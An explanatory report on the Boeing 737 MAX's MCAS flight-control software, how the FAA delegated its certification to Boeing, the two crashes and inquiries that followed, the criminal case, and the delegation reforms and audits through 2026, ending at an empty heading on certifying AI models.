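The MAX had larger engines than the 737 Next Generation, and Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), these changes led Boeing to design the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) so that the aircraft would handle like earlier 737s. MCAS ran in the flight control computer. When the angle of attack became too high, it moved the horizontal stabilizer, the adjustable surface at the tail, to lower the nose.

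Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed turns that get steadily tighter, a maneuver airline pilots rarely fly. Without MCAS, the MAX might not have met the FAA's handling rules. During flight tests, Boeing found that the aircraft also behaved unacceptably near a stall at low speed, so it extended MCAS to low speeds. The tail has less effect when air flows over it more slowly, so Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the stabilizer in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

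The MAX had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly showed a high angle, MCAS would lower the nose in normal flight. Pilots could counter it with the electric trim switches on their control columns, but this also reset MCAS. If the false reading continued, MCAS would activate again five seconds after they released the switches and could add up to another 2.5 degrees of nose-down trim. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) identifies seven safety issues that played a role in the crashes. The FAA (2021) listed the single sensor first and the repeated commands second.

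### How Boeing assessed the danger

Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation as hazardous, one class below catastrophic, and only as major in normal flight. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, shows how Boeing met the limit for hazardous failures of one in ten million flight hours. Boeing multiplied the probability of a system failure by a one in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in an unusual part of its flight envelope at the time. This allowed the system itself to fail as often as once in 10,000 hours.

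The panel objected that the one in 1,000 figure came from guidance on choosing flight tests, not on calculating failure rates. The multiplication also makes little sense for a bad sensor, because a false reading can lead the computer to calculate that the nose is too high and switch MCAS on during an ordinary climb.

Both ratings depended on pilots reacting quickly. The FAA advised test pilots to allow one second for recognizing a fault and three for reacting to it, and Boeing assumed this four-second total in its design. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabilizer would move about 1.1 degrees before the pilots responded, and Boeing expected them to correct that movement without trouble. MCAS would have stopped by itself after a little over two seconds under the original 0.6-degree limit, but it could run for more than nine seconds under the new one.

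In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS, and found the result "catastrophic". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) cites a Boeing document dated 30 March 2016 that records this. Boeing did not give the document to the FAA, and no rule required Boeing to do so. A test pilot ought to respond faster than most airline pilots, though one slow response in a simulator doesn't establish how airline crews would perform.

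The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported the four-second figure. The three-second reaction time goes back at least to 1968, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. A NASA study found that working airline pilots took substantially longer to react, even when they expected the problem.

Boeing also assessed an earlier version of MCAS than the one the FAA certified. Revision C of the software requirements covered only high speeds. Boeing added low speeds in Revision D, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. Boeing regarded high speed as the critical case, so it never updated the system safety assessment beyond Revision C. It also did not add the low-speed function to the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment.

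Another Boeing analysis looked at combinations of failures across the whole aircraft. For the angle-of-attack sensors, it considered only what Boeing took to be the worst case, in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave false readings. Boeing had already rated this combination catastrophic, so it did not repeat the analysis after adding MCAS. The analysis therefore never covered the simpler failure that caused both crashes, false readings from one sensor. Boeing also decided that several MCAS activations were no worse than one, because it assumed the crew would fully correct the trim each time.

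Besides setting off MCAS, a false angle-of-attack reading can make the control column shake to warn of a stall and trigger warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. Pilots have to work out which of these warnings to believe while the nose is dropping. Boeing carried over its assumptions about how pilots would respond from earlier 737s and did not test MCAS and all these warnings together. The company's own design instructions were to remove a hazard, or add protection against it, before relying on pilots. Comparing the readings from the two angle-of-attack sensors would have been an obvious protection.

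### What the FAA knew

Boeing mentioned MCAS at meetings with the FAA in 2012 and 2013 but concentrated on the engines and other changes, according to the Insurance Journal (2020). An internal email from June 2013 suggests that this emphasis was partly deliberate. It describes a plan to present MCAS as part of the 737's existing speed trim system to avoid additional certification requirements and effects on pilot training. An ODA unit member agreed to the plan, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

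The FAA at first let Boeing's ODA accept about 40% of the project's certification plans, and it handed over more as the work went on. By 2016 it had delegated 87% of the certification work, including the flight-control and stabilizer plans that covered MCAS, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The two figures are comparable only if both count certification plans. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that letting a company accept its own plans did not appear to be common at the FAA.

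The FAA was also responsible at first for the system safety documents related to MCAS, but later delegated them. Its Boeing office had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, while about 1,500 people worked in Boeing's ODA. Each Boeing aircraft programme had two FAA technical staff, some of them new to certification. An office that small had a strong reason to delegate work that looked routine.

MCAS looked routine because no single document described it fully. Boeing produced many of its certification documents by revising those for the Next Generation, which scattered the description of MCAS among them. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard assessment, and it arrived when the project was ready for official flight tests, too late to influence the design. The assumptions about pilots were in internal Boeing documents. The panel concluded that FAA engineers could not have learned from the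 official documents what signals MCAS used or how far it could move the stabilizer.

Boeing told the FAA's flight-test personnel that MCAS had been expanded but did not tell the engineers responsible for certifying the system, according to Courthouse News. AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) adds that Boeing did not submit certification documents on the changes. The flight-test staff could judge how the aircraft flew when MCAS worked properly, but it was the certification engineers' job to reconsider what would happen if the system failed.

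Boeing's engineers didn't regard MCAS as new, because a version of it already flew on the company's 767 military tanker. The review panel thought the two versions differed enough that Boeing should have pointed MCAS out to the FAA. MCAS also used the stabilizer to change how heavy the control column felt, which the rules had not anticipated. The panel believed that FAA specialists would probably have opened an issue paper if they had understood this. The extra analysis would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator.

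### Why pilots had not heard of it

The draft operating manual for pilots described MCAS. Boeing removed the description in early 2016, at about the time it extended MCAS to low speeds, and had no formal process for checking that specialists in other fields agreed with the removal. Boeing did not need the FAA's approval, because the FAA approves a separate document, the Airplane Flight Manual, and not the operating manual. FAA guidance let Boeing put most of the operating procedures in the operating manual.

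As a result, the Flight Standardization Board also did not fully understand MCAS when it set the training for pilots. One of Boeing's design objectives for the MAX was that pilots would need only Level B training, which does not require a simulator. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. The FAA told Boeing that the many small differences between the MAX and the 737 Next Generation might together call for more than Level B. Boeing replied that there was no precedent for counting the differences together and that FAA guidance did not require it. The FAA accepted this answer on 26 January 2016.

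Boeing also assumed that MAX pilots would be experienced in flying the 737 Next Generation. This was wrong for airlines that had not previously bought 737s and for new pilots who went straight to the MAX, including the first officer on the Ethiopian flight.

An alert was supposed to warn crews when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. The FAA had certified it as standard equipment, but it did not work on most of the fleet. Boeing knew this and kept delivering aircraft without telling the FAA or pilots.

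### The crashes and the months between them

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air mechanic in Denpasar fitted a MAX 8 with a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor from an older 737 at Malindo Air, a sister airline. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the sensor gave false readings and MCAS pushed the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew to use two switches that cut electric power to the stabilizer. After landing, the captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the stabilizer or the switches.

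The same aircraft took off from Jakarta the next morning as flight 610. MCAS activated more than 20 times. The pilots, both of whom had flown 737s for more than 4,000 hours, countered it each time until they lost control. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea about 12 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. A rescue diver died during the recovery work.

On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive that told crews to use an existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer. It warned of "significant altitude loss, and possible impact with terrain", according to a briefing memo by the U.S. House of Representatives (2019), but did not name MCAS. Boeing told airlines about the system a few days later.

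In December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the software could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. Even this estimate assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly. The agency let the MAX keep flying and relied on the directive to protect passengers while Boeing worked on a fix. About three months later a second MAX crashed, when Boeing had delivered only a small fraction of the planes it expected to build.

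According to HSToday, a later audit found that this risk assessment followed the FAA's process, but that the agency might not consistently use the most effective methods after a safety event. The Joint Authorities Technical Review proposed cutting the risk that the FAA accepts after a fatal crash to between 10% and 25% of the normal level. That seems right, because after a crash the FAA knows that a real crew can fail to handle the fault, and it should have less confidence in a written procedure.

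The panel gave an example of how weak such procedures can be. After a Helios Airways 737 crashed in 2005, the FAA required pilots to put on oxygen masks whenever a cabin altitude warning sounded. An FAA inspector was later riding with an experienced airline's crew when the warning went off, but the pilots did not put on their masks.

On 10 March 2019, the left angle-of-attack sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 began giving false readings soon after take-off from Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times. The pilots cut power to the stabilizer, as the directive instructed, but then had to move it with a hand wheel, which becomes harder to turn as an aircraft flies faster and gets further out of trim. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

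China, the EU and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did so on 13 March 2019. The aircraft stayed grounded in the United States until November 2020.

### What the inquiries found

The 28 members of the Joint Authorities Technical Review and their chair, Christopher Hart, questioned Boeing and FAA staff and spent two weeks examining certification records at Boeing. They found that both organizations had followed the rules for treating the MAX as a derivative, and that nobody at the FAA had doubted that it qualified. The problem was that certification divided the aircraft into many small compliance questions. Some Boeing engineers talked about meeting individual requirements without seeming to appreciate why they existed. The panel looked only at flight controls and related matters, and its members did not have to agree on recommendations.

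Indonesia's accident investigators had the flight recorders and Lion Air's maintenance records, and their final report in October 2019 spread responsibility more widely. It listed nine contributing factors, including Boeing's assumptions about pilots, the reliance on a single sensor, the missing information in the manuals and the alert that didn't work. The investigators also found that an American repair shop had miscalibrated the replacement sensor. A mechanic gave them photographs as proof that he had tested it, but the photographs showed a different aircraft. According to the report, the crew of the previous flight had not reported important details. The investigators also criticized how the pilots of flight 610 divided their work.

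Ethiopia's investigators blamed MCAS in both their interim report of March 2020 and their final report of December 2022. The NTSB agreed about MCAS but argued that the final report included too little about the crew, who it thought could have recovered by following existing procedures. The Ethiopians attributed the sensor's failure to an electrical fault, while the NTSB attributed it to an impact, probably with a bird. Either way, it was a design flaw that losing one exposed sensor could bring down an airliner.

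The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated for 18 months, received about 600,000 pages of records and conducted two dozen official interviews. They blamed pressure to compete with the Airbus A320neo, poor assumptions, concealment by Boeing and an FAA that had grown too close to the company. They documented cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 43% of respondents said the agency delegated too much and 49% expected it not to address safety concerns. These findings show a bad relationship between the FAA and Boeing, but the overruled specialists had objected to other design features, not MCAS.

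The committee also obtained Boeing's November 2016 survey of its ODA unit members, conducted four months before the FAA certified the MAX. Of those who replied, 39% perceived potential undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. It is hard to tell how much of this affected the MAX. The Insurance Journal reports that the inspector general's findings on pressure did not relate directly to work on that aircraft, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review reported signs of undue pressure on unit members working on it.

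The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG) published a timeline without recommendations in June 2020 and an audit in February 2021. The audit concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that the FAA had significantly misunderstood MCAS. The FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of the software until after the first crash. The auditors also found that Boeing's ODA did not ensure enough independence for its members. *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) quotes their conclusion that "much work remains". The FAA agreed to all 14 recommendations. The OIG still lists two as open, one on updating the changed product rule and the other on the FAA specialists who evaluate pilot training.

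After an investigation that began with whistleblowers, Senate Commerce Committee staff concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure. The tests took place while the agency was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again. The staff also said that senior FAA leaders may have obstructed the inspector general's review, so the official timeline could be incomplete.

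### The criminal case

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training evaluators about MCAS. It agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if the company met the terms of the agreement. They also charged Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the 737, but a jury acquitted him in March 2022.

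In May 2024, four months after the door plug accident, the department said that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to build an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but the judge rejected the terms in December 2024. In 2025 the department decided not to prosecute. In return, Boeing promised about $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for families and spending on safety and compliance.

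The judge dismissed the case in November 2025 at the government's request, although he disagreed with the decision. Wicho (2025) concluded in *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio* that Boeing had probably escaped a trial for good. The dismissal left Boeing without a criminal conviction over the crashes.

The case against Boeing is evidence that it deceived the officials who set pilot training requirements. The charge did not cover the choice of a single sensor or the outdated safety assessment, so the case doesn't show why the FAA approved the design.

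### Did delegation cause the failure?

Delegation removed an independent check on MCAS. Boeing employees approved Boeing's safety documents, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. Delegation also kept a warning from reaching the FAA. In 2016, the unit member who questioned the sensor and the repeated activation raised the matter inside Boeing, which did not adequately change the design. Under Boeing's procedures, unit members were to try to solve problems within the ODA first and to submit a summary of any conversation with FAA engineers.

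But FAA engineers would have had to work from the same documents. If they had kept the safety assessment instead of delegating it, they would have read about the weaker, high-speed version of MCAS and a four-second response time that came from the FAA's own guidance. A good engineer might still have asked why the system used one sensor, but the documents made the single sensor hard to notice. The panel also concluded that extensive delegation "does not in itself compromise safety" if the FAA is sufficiently involved, but the FAA was not sufficiently involved in certifying MCAS.

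Withheld information only partly explains why the FAA was willing to delegate the review of MCAS to Boeing. Boeing's 2013 plan to present MCAS as part of an existing system made it look less important, and the FAA never saw the ten-second simulator result. But the agency's flight-test staff knew that MCAS had expanded. Boeing's engineers also seem to have believed much of their own analysis, so a duty to disclose important hazards would not have helped with those that Boeing had wrongly rated as manageable.

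The rules for derivative aircraft made the fault easier to miss. Certification concentrated on changes and the areas they affected, and Boeing had not changed the angle-of-attack sensors. A false reading produced confusing warnings on the older 737, but on the MAX it could also make MCAS move the tail, so the unchanged sensor became far more dangerous. The review panel therefore wanted the FAA to examine areas that affect a change as well as areas affected by it. A new type certificate would probably have forced a broader review, but the existing rules already required Boeing to assess MCAS, and Boeing could have traced the software's inputs back to the sensor as part of that assessment.

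The FAA also made several bad decisions on its own. It published a pilot reaction time that no study supported, let manufacturers keep most operating procedures out of the manual it approved, and assigned only 24 engineers to oversee Boeing. After the Lion Air crash, it knew that MCAS could bring down an aircraft and had estimated that it could cause about 15 more crashes, but it decided to keep the MAX flying. Grounding the aircraft then would have saved the 157 people on the Ethiopian Airlines flight.

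Both crashes originated in Boeing's design, and delegation only partly explains why the FAA failed to stop it. The agency delegated the review of MCAS to Boeing before understanding the system, and did not reconsider when Boeing more than quadrupled how far the software could move the stabilizer. A rule that returned the system to the FAA for review after any such increase would have given the agency a chance to catch the outdated safety assessment before the MAX carried passengers. That rule would have required very few engineers, while ending delegation altogether would have required thousands.

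## How delegation was tightened and then restored after 2019

Congress kept delegation after the MAX crashes but gave the FAA more control over it. The *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act*, which became law on 27 December 2020, changed who may act for the agency, which findings a company may make and what it must disclose. By July 2026, Boeing was again issuing the airworthiness certificates for all its new 737 MAXs and 787s, and Congress was considering a bill that would require FAA staff to explain why they kept routine work instead of delegating it.

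A law that took effect 24 days before the Lion Air crash directed the FAA to speed up certification, partly by making full use of its power to delegate. *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021) reports that the 2020 Act repealed two significant provisions to that effect.

### Who may act for the FAA

Since January 2022, the FAA has had to approve each new member of an ODA unit that works on aircraft or engine design. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, the agency has 30 days to accept or reject a candidate. It sets minimum qualifications, which cover technical skill, knowledge of the rules, good moral character and any recent record of serious violations. It can withdraw its approval at any time and for any reason, and the courts can't review the decision.

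The FAA may let a candidate start work while it decides whether to approve them. If it then rejects the candidate, it must review every decision that person made while waiting. The agency also had to check existing unit members at airliner manufacturers against the new qualifications. It is not allowed to return the power to approve candidates to the companies, although it had expected to do so for experienced companies when it created ODA in 2005.

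This should keep unqualified people out of the units, but that was not the main problem with MCAS. One of Boeing's unit members questioned the sensor and the repeated activation, but the warning stayed inside the company. The rules on communication address that failure more directly. Neither the FAA nor a manufacturer may now prohibit unit members from talking to FAA staff. For makers of large airliners and their engines, the FAA must also assign its own safety specialists to advise the unit members who make findings and to monitor their work. This restores some of the regular contact that individual designees used to have with FAA engineers.

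The Act also made it illegal for a supervisor at an airliner manufacturer to interfere with a unit member's work, and the supervisor can personally face a civil penalty. Interference includes giving a unit member other duties that conflict with the FAA work, as well as harassment, threats and other "blatant or egregious" behaviour meant to influence a decision. A manager who shouts at an engineer to sign a form has probably broken the law. Quietly giving the engineer a smaller pay rise may not be illegal, and that kind of pressure is much harder to prove.

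Unit members must report interference to an office inside their own company, which investigates and sends the results to the FAA. In September 2022 the FAA issued a policy that put these rules into practice by requiring companies to train unit members on them and giving members a clear way to speak to the agency's certification officials at any time. This direct access matters because a company has an interest in the outcome of its own investigation.

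The ban has not ended the problem. According to Anchorage Daily News' *FAA's failing system of monitoring Boeing blasted by federal watchdog* (2024), the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA had not shown how it would resolve allegations of undue pressure on Boeing's unit members. In September 2025 the FAA proposed a $3.1 million penalty against Boeing, mostly for production violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It also alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX that the member had decided did not comply, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. Ryan's *Boeing's $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed* (2026) reports that Boeing later paid without announcing it publicly.

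This case suggests that the new rules do more to detect interference than to deter it. The FAA learned about the interference, which is an improvement on 2016. But $3.1 million is a small sum for Boeing, and delivering an airliner late can also cost a manufacturer a lot.

### What the FAA must know before it delegates

The Act limits delegation for any airliner feature whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. The FAA may not let a company make findings on such a feature, or review the feature's safety assessment, until the agency has validated the assumptions about how people will behave.

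MCAS would have qualified, because Boeing rated an unwanted activation as hazardous in some conditions. The FAA would then have had to examine the four-second response time and ask for the evidence behind it, though it might still have accepted the figure.

A company can still avoid the limit by rating a failure as only major. The limit also doesn't apply if the FAA decides that the work is a "routine task", as MCAS appeared to be. The limit therefore works only if the FAA gets a full and honest description of the design, which the Act's disclosure rules are meant to ensure.

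| What the Act requires | What happened with MCAS |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer must describe any system that changes the flight path without a pilot's command, including how it can fail | Boeing scattered the description among many documents |
| It must disclose any handling problem that would break the rules without software to correct it | Boeing added MCAS to fix the MAX's handling but drew the FAA's attention to other changes |
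| It must submit the safety assessment for such systems | The FAA got a summary, too late to influence the design |
| It must report new information or changes that materially alter what it has already submitted | Boeing did not tell the FAA's certification engineers that it had extended MCAS to low speeds |
| When it asks to amend a type certificate, it must list all new and changed systems known at the start in one document | No single document described MCAS fully |
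| The FAA must ensure that the pilots' manuals describe the system and what to do if it fails | Boeing removed MCAS from the operating manual |

A manufacturer that knowingly breaks the main disclosure rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If someone acting for the manufacturer knowingly makes a false statement about these systems, the FAA must revoke any airline transport pilot certificate that person holds. This would apply to technical pilots like the two who deceived the FAA about MCAS, but not to engineers who sincerely believed a bad analysis.

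The FAA must also check at several set points in each project whether changes have made a system novel or unusual. This comes close to a rule that would have sent MCAS back to the agency when Boeing expanded it. But the check will help only if FAA engineers recognize that increasing a number in a familiar system can be enough to make it a different one.

Two other provisions deal with the FAA's own organization. For each new airliner, the agency must form a team of specialists in fields such as software, flight controls, human factors and pilot training, and the team can include people from NASA or the Air Force. The team advises on which findings the FAA should keep, and the agency must answer each recommendation in writing. The team is therefore responsible for looking at the whole aircraft, which nobody at the FAA had done effectively for the MAX.

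The Act also lets FAA employees, as well as manufacturers, appeal certification decisions. An appeal can reach the agency's head of aviation safety, who must explain the decision in writing. Officials who have private conversations with the company during the appeal must disclose them. FAA engineers now have a formal way to object when their managers side with the manufacturer, but they may not use it often because it means challenging those managers.

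### How much of the Act is in force

The law requires approval of unit members, bans interference and limits delegation, and the FAA has issued its policy on interference. The design provisions have had one full trial, the MAX-10. That case was unusually favourable because everybody involved knew about MCAS and was looking for similar problems, whereas the next dangerous feature may be on an aircraft with no such history.

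The FAA was late in carrying out other parts of the Act. Congress wanted a final rule on manufacturers' safety management systems by early 2023, and the FAA issued it in April 2024. The rule was supposed to make manufacturers collect feedback from airlines and pilots to check that assumptions from the design review remained valid, and to give their employees a confidential way to report hazards. Work on the changed product rule was still unfinished more than five years after the Act. This gap is important because the FAA approved the MAX under that rule.

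Congress also authorized $27 million a year for three years to recruit and keep engineers, inspectors and other specialists. But an authorization only permits spending, and the FAA was still short of inspectors in 2026.

### The expert panel on Boeing

The Act required the FAA to convene an expert panel within 30 days to review the safety culture of companies with an ODA for airliners, which in practice meant Boeing. The panel began work in February 2023, about two years late, and reported in February 2024.

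Congress specified the makeup of the 24-member panel. Five members came from the FAA and two from NASA. Six represented unions of pilots, factory workers, aircraft designers and the FAA's engineers and inspectors. Four came from airlines and four from other companies with ODAs, and the rest were two independent engineers and a lawyer. The panel could enter Boeing's premises, read unredacted records and interview employees. It needed ten votes to publish a finding and 18 to make a recommendation, so any seven members could block a recommendation. The panel still made 53, which are hard to dismiss as the opinion of one faction.

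The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents and conducted more than 250 interviews. It found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees on safety culture. Boeing had adopted the vocabulary of safety management, but many employees did not understand their part in it, and the procedures kept changing. The panel also thought pilots had too little influence on the design of Boeing's aircraft.

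Boeing had reorganized its ODA unit to better protect members from managers with deadlines to meet, and the panel agreed that this had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation. But the panel found that retaliation was still possible, particularly through pay and the rankings that determine who loses work first, and the interference ban handles such subtle pressure poorly.

Boeing said it had taken important steps towards a better safety culture but had more work to do. Two days after the report came out, and less than two months after the door plug accident, the FAA gave the company 90 days to produce a plan for fixing its quality problems that took account of the panel's findings. Boeing delivered the plan at the end of May. The FAA later said it had "worked closely with Boeing" as the company carried out the recommendations, though this is more about the effort than the result.

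The DOT Office of Inspector General was more critical. *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) called these processes "not effective" and made 16 recommendations, according to Flying's *DOT Audit*. The auditors found that the FAA had no effective system for overseeing individual Boeing factories and had not assessed whether Boeing's safety management system worked. A staff memo from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024) criticized Boeing's "lack of candor" and the FAA's habit of reacting to problems after they appeared.

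The FAA renewed Boeing's ODA for three years from 1 June 2025. After reading the panel's report, it could instead have limited, suspended or ended the authorization, or made its return depend on particular improvements. Renewal was probably unavoidable, because the agency could not have taken over the unit's work. The three-year limit at least forces the FAA to consider Boeing's performance again by mid-2028.

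### How Boeing got its certificates back

In 2019 the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX. It did the same for the 787 in 2022 because of production problems. Boeing had already suspended 787 deliveries in May 2021 after concerns about how it proposed to inspect the aircraft, according to AviTrader (2022). Boeing's unit kept its other functions, which shows that the FAA can withdraw one delegated task without replacing the whole unit.

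From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA took turns issuing the certificates, switching each week. The FAA said this would free its inspectors to check whether mechanics were following the approved design and whether employees felt able to report problems.

On 17 July 2026, the FAA (2026) announced that Boeing would issue all the certificates for both models from 20 July. It cited eight months of data in which the FAA and Boeing had made "comparable" findings about production quality. The FAA would continue its inspections and audits and closely observe Boeing's safety management system and culture. By that summer it had also raised the limit on MAX production from 38 to 47 a month, according to Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*.

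### The alternating weeks as an experiment

Having Boeing and the FAA inspect in alternating weeks was a better test than comparing Boeing's results in 2026 with the FAA's in 2024. Factories change over time, as workers gain experience and suppliers get better or worse. Alternating meant that both inspected aircraft built under roughly the same conditions.

The FAA's announcement did not include the number of aircraft, the number of faults or a definition of "comparable". If Boeing delivered MAXs at its production rate of 42 a month for eight months, the sample would include about 336 of them, or 168 for each side. The 787s would add to this, but Boeing builds far fewer of them.

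A sample of that size is large enough to detect whether Boeing's inspectors are missing common faults. Suppose that one aircraft in five has a fault that a careful inspector would find, such as a badly fitted panel. The FAA would find about 34 in its half. If Boeing's inspectors missed half of the faults in their share, they would report about 17, and a gap that large would probably not be due to chance.

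It is much harder to compare inspectors on rare faults. Suppose the FAA found six examples of a fault and Boeing found none. If both were equally good at finding it, the chance that one of them would find all six would be one in 32, or about 3%. Researchers usually treat a result with less than a 5% chance as a real difference. With only five examples, the chance would be one in 16, which is above that threshold. Six faults in 168 aircraft is one in 28, so for any rarer fault, the comparison would usually fail to distinguish a careful inspector from one who missed every case.

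| How common the fault is | Expected on each side's 168 aircraft | If Boeing missed half | If Boeing missed all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 aircraft in 5 | 34 | Probably noticeable | Obvious |
| 1 in 20 | 8 | Could easily be chance | Probably noticeable |
| 1 in 100 | 2 | Not noticeable | Could easily be chance |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.2 | Not noticeable | Not noticeable |

To show that Boeing was overlooking a fault that affects one aircraft in 1,000, Boeing and the FAA would each have to certify about 6,000 aircraft. At a combined 42 a month, that would take about 24 years. The missing door plug bolts were probably a fault this rare.

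A low count of findings is also ambiguous, because the inspector may have received good aircraft or may not have looked very hard. If Boeing and the FAA overlook the same hidden faults, their results will match. The aircraft that lost its door plug would probably have passed whether Boeing or the FAA was issuing certificates that week.

Boeing also knew that the FAA was comparing the results and would return the work if they matched. This gave its inspectors strong reason to be careful and its managers strong reason not to interfere. Those incentives are weaker now that Boeing has passed the test.

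The FAA could get better evidence by reinspecting a random sample of the aircraft Boeing has passed, without saying in advance which ones. Every serious fault it found would be one Boeing had missed, so the agency would not have to infer Boeing's mistakes from two separate groups of aircraft. Reinspection would still miss faults behind the panels, but it would need far fewer inspectors than checking every aircraft and could continue for as long as Boeing issues certificates.

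The July decision to return the certificates to Boeing makes sense if FAA inspectors do more good on the factory floor than at the end of the line, even if Boeing's inspectors are slightly worse than the FAA's. But the comparison is weak evidence that the two groups of inspectors are equally good, and the benefit depends on the FAA having enough people to send to the factory floor. Mitch Behm, the department's deputy inspector general, testified in March 2026 that the agency was struggling to complete all its required inspections. Bloomberg Government's *FAA Inspector Shortage Threatens Air Safety, Watchdog Warns* (2026) quotes his testimony that the FAA sometimes inspects by video when an inspector would normally have to be there in person.

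The comparison also tested only the last check on each aircraft, which a MAX with the original MCAS would have passed. It did not test whether Boeing's unit can judge a safety assessment or an assumption about how fast pilots react. The FAA could test that by, for example, having its own engineers independently repeat a sample of the unit's design findings and comparing the conclusions.

### Pressure to delegate more

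Broderick says in *How The Boeing 737 MAX Crashes Derailed A Century Of Delegation* that approvals of new products are taking longer than ever, partly because the 2020 Act requires extra scrutiny. Delays can also harm safety if they keep airlines flying older aircraft with fewer protections.

Makers of electric air taxis have complained most about the wait. At a congressional hearing in December 2025, their executives said that the standards for new kinds of aircraft were unclear and the process was hard to follow. In February 2026, members of both parties introduced a bill to change this. The original House text of the *Aviation Innovation and Global Competitiveness Act* (Nehls, 2026) would require the FAA to publish new guidance on delegation within 90 days. The guidance would have to set criteria for deciding which applicants are eligible and whether findings are routine or safety-critical.

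Published criteria for separating routine from safety-critical findings would be useful. The 2020 Act lets the FAA delegate routine tasks early, and clear criteria would make it harder to classify an important system as routine. The bill would also require the agency to specify when a problem warrants an issue paper. This could help too, since nobody opened one for MCAS.

The bill's other change to delegation is more worrying. When the FAA decides not to use a company's representatives for routine work, it would need a process for documenting the decision and having managers review it. The bill has no matching requirement for decisions to delegate, so it would take an FAA engineer more work to keep a finding than to delegate it. The FAA's mistake with MCAS was to delegate too early, and it would be safer to require a written reason in both cases.

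*Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Senate committee approved an amended version of the bill on 22 July, with three senators recorded against it. The amendment made the bill's certification timelines explicitly non-binding. A House committee followed on 15 September and kept the requirement for delegation guidance, according to *House Panel Advances AAM Certification Bill* (Ryan, 2026). The original text covered delegation for aircraft and engines in general, but Inman and colleagues describe the guidance as applying to air taxis and similar aircraft. If that narrower reading is right, the guidance would affect new companies with little certification experience more than it would affect Boeing.

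### Auditors return to the FAA

On 20 November 2026, four months after Boeing regained its certificates, the inspector general announced an audit of how the FAA oversees aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers. Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026) reports that the door plug accident was one reason for the audit. The office had last audited the FAA's oversight of suppliers in 2008. In its 2024 report, it found that FAA inspectors were not making sure that suppliers did first article inspections, which check that a supplier can make a part to the approved design before producing it in quantity.

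The auditors will also examine the FAA's recently revised method for assessing risk at manufacturers, according to the German news report *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen*. The old method couldn't show whether a particular Boeing factory was getting worse. The audit has produced no findings yet, and the FAA has promised to cooperate.

Boeing plans to cut about 2,500 jobs, or 5% of its commercial workforce, partly through layoffs, while it tries to raise MAX production. Before the door plug accident, the company never assessed the risk of losing experienced workers. Its safety management system is now compulsory, so the FAA can ask to see an assessment this time.

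### Conditions for trusting a company with the work

The reforms since 2020 treat the following safeguards as conditions for delegating the regulator's work to a manufacturer. The FAA is probably furthest from meeting the staffing condition.

- The regulator approves each person who acts for it and can remove that person at any time.
- Those people can speak to the regulator's staff without asking their managers.
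- Managers who pressure them face personal penalties.
- The company discloses dangerous functions and failures early, and again whenever the design changes.
- The regulator checks the assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates findings on anything that could cause serious harm.
- The regulator can take back a single task, and returns it in stages after checking the company's results.
- The regulator employs enough experts to check a sample of the work and to recognize when the company has got it wrong.
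- Outside auditors with access to the records examine both the company and the regulator.

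## Whether an AI model can be certified like an aircraft design

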